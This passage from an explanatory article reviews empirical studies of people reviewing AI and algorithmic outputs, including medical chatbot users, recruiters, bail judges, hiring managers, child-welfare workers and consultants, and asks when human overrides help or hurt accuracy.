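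If the difference is real, it could be because a translator can check the meaning of each sentence against the original, while a consultant has no original to compare a crisis plan with. The translators also rated their familiarity with AI tools higher, at 4.15 out of 5 compared with 3.62 for the professionals. They may have been more willing to leave a good sentence alone. Their shorter working times with larger models are consistent with this, although they could also have made the same number of changes more quickly.

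The translator trial can't show whether people improved the AI's translations, because Merali did not grade any that the models produced alone. Review could have made the translations worse even though the revised versions improved as the models' compute increased. If the models' own translations improved by 0.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, as their memos did in the later trial, the revised versions improved only half as much, and at some point the translators would have started to make the text worse.

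### Researchers editing AI-written abstracts

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary editing, because its participants began with a complete text. The researchers took 45 computer science papers published in 2024 and had GPT-4o write a new abstract for each from extracts of the paper. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science, most of them students, and gave each person three abstracts to edit. Three people gave malformed responses, leaving 297 in the analysis. Some people edited GPT-4o's abstracts and others edited the published ones. The researchers told half of each group where the text had come from.

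Three graduate students or researchers then compared each edited abstract with the published one, without knowing its source. They scored it from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the two were equally good and anything higher counted as a vote to accept. The editors earned $15, plus another $15 if one of their abstracts, chosen at random, won at least two of the three votes.

| | Average edit (characters) | Accepted |
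|---|---|---|
| Published abstract, source hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| Published abstract, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI abstract, source hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI abstract, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

The judges accepted the edited AI abstracts about as often as the edited published ones. Telling editors that an AI had written the text may have raised the acceptance rate from 70.6% to 77.3%, but chance could account for the difference. Hazra and colleagues also found that abstracts with more edits were more likely to be accepted. On its face, this is the opposite of the pattern in Merali's memos, where human involvement seemed to lower the quality of good AI work.

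But the editors decided for themselves how much to change, and a careful editor may make both more changes and better ones. Heavier editing by a careless person may not have the same effect. More editing also didn't always go with better results in the table, since the editors who knew that an AI had written their abstract made the fewest changes and had the highest acceptance rate.

The judges never saw an unedited AI abstract, so the AI-only baseline is missing here too. The editors improved GPT-4o's originals considerably if the judges would have accepted 60% of them, but did harm if the figure would have been 85%. The results for the published abstracts show how hard it is to guess. The judges accepted about 73% of the edited versions of these, which should mean that most edits improved text that had already passed peer review at a leading conference. That is possible, but the judges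 were asked whether the edited abstract did "adequate justice" to the research, and some may have scored any adequate abstract above 50. Having them also score unedited abstracts of both kinds would have shown how generous they were.

When they did not know the source, most editors changed AI abstracts less than published ones, but those with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers notice habits of AI prose that others take for good style. They do not report whether the heavier edits by people with doctorates won more votes, so we can't tell whether these editors were correcting real faults or only removing a style they disliked.

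## Members of the public using chatbots to judge symptoms

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache usually has no medical training, but still has to decide whether the answer is right and what to do about it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this, in one of the few trials with all three arms.

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in Britain between August and October 2024. Most of them had no medical training, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the right course of action from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did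 not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they considered relevant. Naming any condition on the doctors' list counted as a right answer.

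| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming a condition. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which puts its success rate at no more than about 48%. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for random guessing, and when they were wrong they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

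The chatbots therefore made people worse at naming the illness and no better at deciding what to do. Even so, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answer got lost

The 94.9% in the table comes from tests of the models alone, in which Bean and colleagues gave them the whole scenario, written by doctors, and asked the two questions directly. Participants had to decide what to tell the chatbot, and it could only work with that. The table therefore does not show that participants received answers that were 94.9% right and ruined most of them. To see where the loss occurred, the researchers also searched the conversations for any mention of a relevant condition. They found one in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+.

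| Stage | Relevant condition present | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% | – |
| The chatbot mentions it in conversation | 68.6% | 26 points |
| The participant names it at the end | below 34.5% | at least 34 points |

Only the last stage is a review, and it accounts for at least 34 points of the 60-point gap. The AI-only baseline for this review is the 68.6% that the chatbots achieved with the information they had.

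The first 26 points lost combine people's omissions with the chatbots' own mistakes. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never added any more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out the pain's location, severity and frequency. Nine out of 30 is 30%, close to the 26 points lost, but the sample is small, and a chatbot can sometimes suggest the right condition from an incomplete description.

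The chatbots also made their own mistakes. Two gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Another recommended calling an Australian emergency number. In the most serious case, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues note that only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The omission is important, but the remaining symptoms can also mean meningitis, so the advice to lie down was dangerous even without that detail.

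### Choosing among the chatbot's suggestions

On average, the chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the doctors' list. They were hardly better than chance at choosing which of the chatbot's suggestions to keep. Dropping a relevant condition was a harmful correction, and keeping an irrelevant one was a false acceptance.

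The scoring exaggerates this failure somewhat. One match was enough and wrong conditions were not penalized, so a participant who copied every suggestion would have scored as well as the chatbot, and dropping a suggestion could lower the score but never raise it. Participants named about 60% as many conditions as the chatbots suggested. If they had kept 60% of the suggestions at random, they would have kept a relevant one in roughly a little over 41% of cases. Most of the 34-point loss could therefore have come from shortening the list without knowing which conditions were relevant. Naming several conditions may also have raised the models' scores when they were tested alone.

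The choice of action does not have this problem, because everyone had to pick one option. For that choice, the gap between the models alone and people with chatbots was at least 12 points. The gap was clear for GPT-4o and Command R+, but chance could explain it for Llama 3. Bean and colleagues counted mentions only for conditions, so it is unclear how much of this smaller gap came from people rejecting good advice.

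Some participants improved on what the chatbot told them. In a kidney stone scenario, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms, and the user steered the conversation back to the right conclusion. Another participant held back some symptoms and used them to test the chatbot's suggestions. Others relied on less reliable signals, including one who justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

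Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time. Real people did considerably worse on both measures. Information seems to get lost in conversation even when a language model plays both parts, though the simulated patients chose the right action about as often as the models did alone.

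The participants were not ill. They received £2.25 for reading about someone else's symptoms, and a person in pain might describe their own symptoms more fully and think harder about the reply. But a real patient has no written summary to consult, and *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, reports that users may leave out context without meaning to, which can lead to misleading answers.

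### Can readers recognise a bad answer?

The review step is easier to study if everyone reads a finished answer and nobody has to describe symptoms. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took this approach in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which NEJM AI published in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They collected 150 medical questions that people had put to doctors on the website HealthTap, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and 56% of the answers went into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group.

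Shekar and colleagues then showed members of the public 30 answers from doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. One group of 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time, no better than random guessing. A second group of 96 rated the answers without knowing the source.

| | Judged valid | Trust (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
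|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI answers | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Low-accuracy AI answers | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors' answers | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers could barely tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones, if at all. They accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers and eight percentage points more of the high-accuracy ones. Chance could plausibly explain this difference, since there was only moderate evidence against chance even for the 14-point gap between high-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers.

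Taken at face value, the ratings mean that readers rejected 13% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. If they had replaced each rejected bad answer with a right one and each rejected good answer with a wrong one, their review would have broken even with an AI that was right about 72% of the time. GPT-3 was right less often than that, so its readers would have helped slightly. With a model that was right more often, they would have done harm. Even this calculation is generous to the readers, because in practice someone who doubts a medical answer often has no better one to put in its place.

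The accuracy labels are open to doubt. An answer could be placed in the low-accuracy group because three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers were questionable rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to rate the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers much lower. Some of the low-accuracy answers that readers trusted may therefore have been better than their label.

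The readers may also have been rewarding clarity, since they found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, some of which were hurried notes. They also reported what they would do as imaginary patients, which may differ from what they would do as real ones. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, notes that much of the evidence on using chatbots for symptoms also rests on people's stated intentions.

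A chatbot may be much more useful to someone with some medical knowledge, although AI can mislead physicians too. In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. A medical student knows which symptoms to report and can often see why a suggested diagnosis does or doesn't fit. The trial's figures don't include an AI-only baseline, though.

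### Novices answering biology questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people far more time and better tools than Bean and colleagues did. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests, and 47 with technical backgrounds took the programming tests. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

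Using the models raised the novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, and novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But on most of the tests, the best model scored even higher on its own. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Best model alone | Novices with models |
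|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | 0.605 | 0.422 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.492 | 0.253 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.211 | 0.278 |

Unlike the people describing symptoms to a chatbot, these novices had the full question and could pass it on word for word, so missing information is a less likely explanation for their losses on the first two tests. Checking the answers was a bigger problem. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify what they were told, and roughly half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Even when they were completely confident in an answer, they scored only about 0.45 on average. Zhang and colleagues also found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which would make sense if many of their changes were harmful.

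The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to the novices, who could not know in advance which model would score highest. They did better than the average model on some tests. On another, they scored 0.413 and the average model scored 0.411.

The novices' clear win on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on less structured, open-ended tasks. But they list both this test and LAB-Bench as multiple-choice tests with a single right answer, and the novices lost by a wide margin on LAB-Bench.

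The break-even rule offers another explanation, since the best model was right on only about a fifth of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, compared with about 60% on LAB-Bench. The novices could also compare several models, search the web and ask for a long research report, while each model tested alone answered once, without worked examples. These advantages should help most on questions that a model cannot answer on its first attempt.

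The win could also be partly spurious. A few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. If some participants also saw the answers, their scores would overstate what they and the models achieved together. Chance could also have affected the result more, because the ten participants gave fewer answers than planned. Running the models alone, with web access and several attempts per question, would show whether the novices added anything.

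### What newer models might change

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ date from 2024, GPT-3 is older, and even the models in the biology study are well behind those of late 2026. Better models could widen the gap, because people would have more correct answers to reject. They could also narrow it by prompting users for symptoms they left out and giving one clear recommendation instead of a list.

The studies closest to a repeat of Bean and colleagues' trial cover only parts of it. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge how urgently a patient needs care. It compared exam-style questions with messages written as a patient might write them. No real users took part, so the study is relevant to measuring the AI-only baseline but not to what people do with the advice.

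Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) studied real users with real symptoms in *SymptomAI*. Between June 2025 and April 2026, they randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers judged accuracy by whether the top five suggestions included the diagnosis the user later reported receiving from a healthcare provider.

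The four interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Those that followed the standard questions doctors ask were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that chance could explain. Chatbots can therefore recover much of what people leave out by asking them questions, which requires no medical knowledge from the user. This matters for the first stage of the loss in Bean and colleagues' trial.

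A chatbot that interviews users about their symptoms may not help them choose among the diagnoses it suggests. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbots' lists, while Bean and colleagues scored what people concluded from them. A user who receives five possible diagnoses still has to decide which to take seriously, and a longer list makes it easier to choose badly. Asking users of an interviewing chatbot to name their likely condition and next step would show whether they still discard the right suggestion once the chatbot has the facts it needs.

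## Recruiters, managers and judges overriding predictions

Recruiters try to predict who will be good at a job, and bail judges try to predict which defendants will return to court. Many of them now see an algorithm's prediction and may overrule it. If the outcome later becomes known, researchers can score these overrides against it instead of relying on a grader's opinion. The reviewers in the studies below were experienced in their jobs, but that does not necessarily make them good at these predictions.

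### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold and ignore everything else. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so there was a right answer for every applicant.

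Recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three AI tools, assigned at random. The weaker tool was right about 75% of the time, the better one about 85%, and the third always. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their tool was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without feedback, and could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy. The table combines the unaided group's averages with Dell'Acqua's estimates of each tool's effect.

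| | AI alone right | Recruiters right | Followed the AI | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | – | 20.2 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that the better AI made recruiters careless. Compared with recruiters given the weaker AI, they followed their AI more often, spent less time on each application and judged less accurately. On this view, a firm might get better decisions by giving its staff the weaker AI.

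Collins (2024) drew nearly the opposite lesson in a blog post, *Human-AI collaboration*. Recruiters who used the better AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. With the weaker AI, recruiters' good and bad changes cancelled out.

Dell'Acqua's figures support Collins on accuracy. Recruiters overrode the better AI in about 26 of every 100 cases and ended up with almost 11 fewer right answers than it gave. Together, these figures imply that they spoiled about 18 right recommendations and repaired about eight of the 15 wrong ones. Paying more attention to the AI's errors would not have been enough. If they had repaired all 15 and still spoiled 18 right answers, they would have reached only 82%. (The same calculation for the weaker AI has recruiters repairing almost 95% of its errors, which is hard to believe of people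 who were right 72% of the time unaided. The reported rates of following the AI may therefore be rough.)

The evidence for carelessness is also mixed. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the weaker AI took ten seconds longer, although they did not open significantly more of the applicants' details. They did one percentage point better than recruiters with the better AI, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.52).

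Dell'Acqua's case is stronger on a second measure, a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Recruiters using the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher than those using the better AI, a borderline statistically significant difference. Collins doubts that this would replicate. The instructions also described the better AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", which may have affected how people behaved.

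In the paper, recruiters with high-quality AI were right slightly more often than those with none, though chance could explain that difference too. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted by Collins, states instead that they made worse decisions.

Dell'Acqua's argument also relies on a mathematical model in which a person either copies the AI or makes an effort, and effort always produces the right answer. In this model, a better AI can lower accuracy because people may stop trying. But recruiters who had no AI to copy were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the model excludes people who overrate their own judgment and overrule a more accurate AI. The recruiters' results look much more like that case. Even those who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time overrode it in 15% of cases.

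### The outcomes that nobody sees

Employers and courts can rarely score every decision as Dell'Acqua did, because the decision itself determines whether they see the outcome needed to judge it. This is called the selection problem. Nobody learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, or whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants and a judge detains ten of them. How good those overrides were depends on how many of the ten would have committed crimes if released. The records of the 90 people who went free don't show this, so a researcher needs some other way to estimate it.

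### Managers who hired against a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score, with green the most promising. Managers saw the scores but could hire whomever they liked. The firms particularly wanted people who would stay, because half of the workers who left did so within about three months, after weeks of paid training.

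The test contained useful information. After its introduction, new hires stayed about 25% longer, even though managers were free to ignore its ratings. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a higher score. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool of applicants. Suppose three greens and two lower-scoring yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager has chosen the yellow over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the manager's exception rate is one third. The average rate in the study was 22%.

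Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. Workers hired by managers who rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) stayed about 15% longer than those hired by managers who often did (the 90th). If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers, or at least no worse ones.

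This comparison avoids part of the selection problem because it needs outcomes only for applicants who were hired. But some managers may have faced unusually weak greens. Others may have hired yellows only because the greens turned them down, which the data can't rule out because they don't include job offers. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where refusals are less likely to explain a yellow hire.

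They also had partial evidence of how long passed-over applicants would have stayed, because managers sometimes hired them in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too small to be sure of. The gap was clearer when reds were hired first: the greens and yellows passed over for them stayed 14% and 12% longer. But applicants who still want the job a month later may have fewer alternatives, which could itself make them stay.

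Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work, which could be a reasonable trade. Among the roughly one quarter of hires with data on output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people.

The study is good evidence that frequent overriding was associated with worse hires, but it has no AI-only baseline because no firm hired strictly by the test. A few well-chosen exceptions might still produce better hires than none.

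### Judges who overrode a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did estimate such a baseline. They studied 62 bail judges and almost 38,000 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. By law, they could consider only these two risks, so there was a clear standard for judging their decisions.

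A lenient judge releases more defendants than a strict one, and so may see more misconduct even if both predict it equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

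The selection problem arises again here because some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed that all or none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released.

To narrow this range, they used the court's rota, which matched judges with defendants almost at random within each shift. Judges therefore saw similar people but released different shares of them. The estimate took three steps:

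1. Take all defendants below a certain risk score, and plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released.
2. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if everyone in the group went free.
3. Repeat this for other risk scores, which gives the algorithm's expected misconduct at each judge's release rate.

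About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as about 40%. A judge can only do worse than random if the people they jailed would have been less likely to misbehave than the people they released.

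Overall, 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents, about 15 per 100 defendants instead of 13, because more people would have been free.

The method depends on extending the line correctly. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst case beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% did worse, so judges did not seem to be accepting more minor misconduct in order to prevent serious crime.

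In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results for algorithms from a randomised trial of a different bail risk score. Showing the score to a judge did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score made them less accurate. They studied a different decision and measured accuracy differently from the earlier research, so both results may be right. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. His estimate doesn't measure whether judges improve on an algorithm's advice.

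Pressure to follow the algorithm may not help much either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates barely changed.

### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. High-skill and low-skill judges overrode it about equally often and for similar kinds of defendant. Years of experience did not predict skill, but former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group.

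High-skill and low-skill judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decided whether to require money for release. High-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford, and less on race. In court, they ordered treatment for drugs or alcohol more often, while low-skill judges relied more on cash bail.

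Low-skill judges also overreacted to alarming cases. After hearing a case in which someone already on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they released unrelated defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed. Across all judges, misconduct did not fall noticeably after such cases, so the extra detentions apparently achieved little.

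The better judges are hard to identify individually because each judge's results are so noisy. The researchers therefore counted judges as high-skill unless there was at least a 90% chance that they did worse than the algorithm, so some of the "high-skill" judges probably did worse too. And if treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some of the others may have been better at helping defendants than at predicting their behavior.

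### Why people may still need the power to override

These judges show that private information can make an override worthwhile, although most of their colleagues had the same kind of information and used it badly. A second reason to allow overrides is that a score may leave out something the organisation cares about. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had to consider mathematics alone, so choosing a candidate who was weaker at mathematics but better for the job would have counted as an error. In the bail study, about a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. However, fairer judges also tended to be more accurate.

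A third reason is that algorithms can malfunction. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. A technical fault wrongly set some of the data behind the score to zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

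Workers investigated almost 60% of calls whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with about 30% of other calls with displayed scores in that range. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The system marked the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, which workers could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all calls with this mark and 57% of those marked by mistake.

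The workers had information and experience that many reviewers lack. They heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. They could therefore make a sensible decision about a family without knowing that the score was wrong. A worker who had always relied on the score might not have done as well.

The selection problem also affects this study, because only an investigation shows whether a family needs help. Recalculated scores partly solve this, since they exist for every call, but they are still predictions. Among investigated calls with scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers had picked up on real risks. But some recalculated scores may have included details that changed after the call.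 If an investigation revealed those details, a score could look too low partly because workers had investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such changes mattered less than the technical fault.

They did not test whether the workers did better overall than the score alone. A reviewer can help during a malfunction and still do harm the rest of the time. The example reviewer in the first section improved a model that was right 70% of the time but worsened one that was right 95% of the time. If a fault cut the better model's accuracy to 70%, it would have to affect about 23% of cases before that reviewer did more good than harm overall. The figure would be lower if the fault were more severe, or if the reviewer could recognise when the system had failed and otherwise left its output alone.

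## Reviewers who accept wrong AI answers

Dell'Acqua's recruiters ended up less accurate than the better AI because they overruled so many of its right answers. When a reviewer instead accepts a wrong answer, the output stays the same, but whoever uses it next may check it less carefully because a person has approved it.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. If customers know that nobody has checked the answers, they might spot half of the errors, so 50 get through. If a reviewer approves all 1,000 answers without changing any, customers who trust the review might spot only one error in ten, so 90 get through. A rater who approves wrong answers during training can do similar harm by teaching the reward model to score such answers highly.

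Most studies of false acceptance measure how much worse people do after seeing a wrong AI answer than they do unaided, not whether they do better than the AI. If every AI answer is wrong, a person who is misled half the time still does better than the AI.

### Checking figures in emissions reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people on Prolific check figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, which let them control the errors. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of their values were wrong.

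The researchers randomly varied three things. When they rejected a value, some reviewers had to type in the right one, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three values each reviewer saw were either all right or all wrong. Half of the reviewers could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

Only the first of these made a noticeable difference. Reviewers who had to supply a correction rejected fewer values, so they accepted more wrong ones but also more right ones. They judged 68% of the values correctly, compared with 66% for the other group. That advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the reviewers.

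Beck and colleagues attribute the drop in rejections to the extra work that rejecting a value required. Accepting a value took one click, while rejecting it meant searching the table for a better one. Similarly, survey researchers have long seen people start to avoid an answer once they notice that it brings follow-up questions.

Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, though. Most of the reviewers' objections were justified, so dropping some at random would have lowered their accuracy. It held steady or rose, so they must have dropped a larger proportion of their mistaken objections than of their justified ones. A reviewer who has a vague doubt but can't find a better number may sensibly keep the original. Requiring a correction might therefore do more good than harm with a more accurate AI, because there would be more correct values to protect.

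The bonus may have failed because it was too small, or because reviewers were already doing their best. The errors they missed suggest that lack of knowledge was a bigger obstacle than lack of effort. They caught 82% of values with typos, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of values that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules were on the screen. Lack of knowledge also led reviewers to reject a correct value. In a table from BlackBerry, only 21% accepted the correct suggestion, which required knowing two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity to recognise as correct.

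Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, the researchers surveyed 3,187 people about AI and automation, and 1,230 of them later checked the tables. Those with less favourable views of AI accepted fewer wrong values and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. People who had skipped the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts, and they are probably closer to the usual online workforce.

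Hiring sceptics on this evidence would be risky. More than half of the scored values were wrong, which gave suspicious reviewers an advantage. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the sceptics' needless objections would matter far more, and the enthusiasts might do better.

### Consultants and a case designed to mislead

The BCG brand strategy case, in which GPT-4 missed a clue in the interview notes, tested whether professionals would accept a wrong answer in their own line of work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in Organization Science in 2026, reports the 2023 experiment. The 373 consultants who worked on this case had to tell a fictional company which of its brands had the most growth potential. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when given all the material.

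| | Right recommendation | Average time | Coherence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The training consisted of videos and documents on how to use the tool effectively. Consultants who received it scored almost 11 points lower than those who had GPT-4 alone, though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.08). On a separate set of tasks about launching a new shoe, which GPT-4 handled well, the same training slightly improved people's work. The most likely reason is that the training encouraged people to rely on the AI, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The trained group also spent less time working, which fits this explanation.

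GPT-4 alone would have failed the case, but most consultants who used it still reached the right answer. A firm choosing between GPT-4 alone and GPT-4 with a consultant should therefore have kept the consultant, though the consultant would have done better on this problem without GPT-4.

A wrong answer that a reviewer accepts can mislead the next reader. Graders who had not been told the right answer scored each recommendation for coherence, meaning how clear and persuasive it was. Among consultants who got the case wrong, those without AI averaged 5.3, and using GPT-4 added roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points. A wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 scored about 7, while a right one written without it scored about 6. The figure of 7 is imprecise because only about 20 people without AI got the case wrong. Still, a client who judged these memos by how well they were argued would often have preferred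 the wrong one.

The experiment used a single case, which the researchers picked because GPT-4 failed it, so it can't show how often consultants face such problems. A newer model might find the clue in the interviews, but the same risk would remain with other problems. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* argues that people can't easily tell which ones. An AI may easily do one task and be unable to do another that seems equally hard to a consultant.

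### Nurses judging intensive-care patients

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied how people respond to an AI in cases ranging from where it was most right to where it was most misleading. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten real patients from past intensive-care records. Most of the students were undergraduates, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*.

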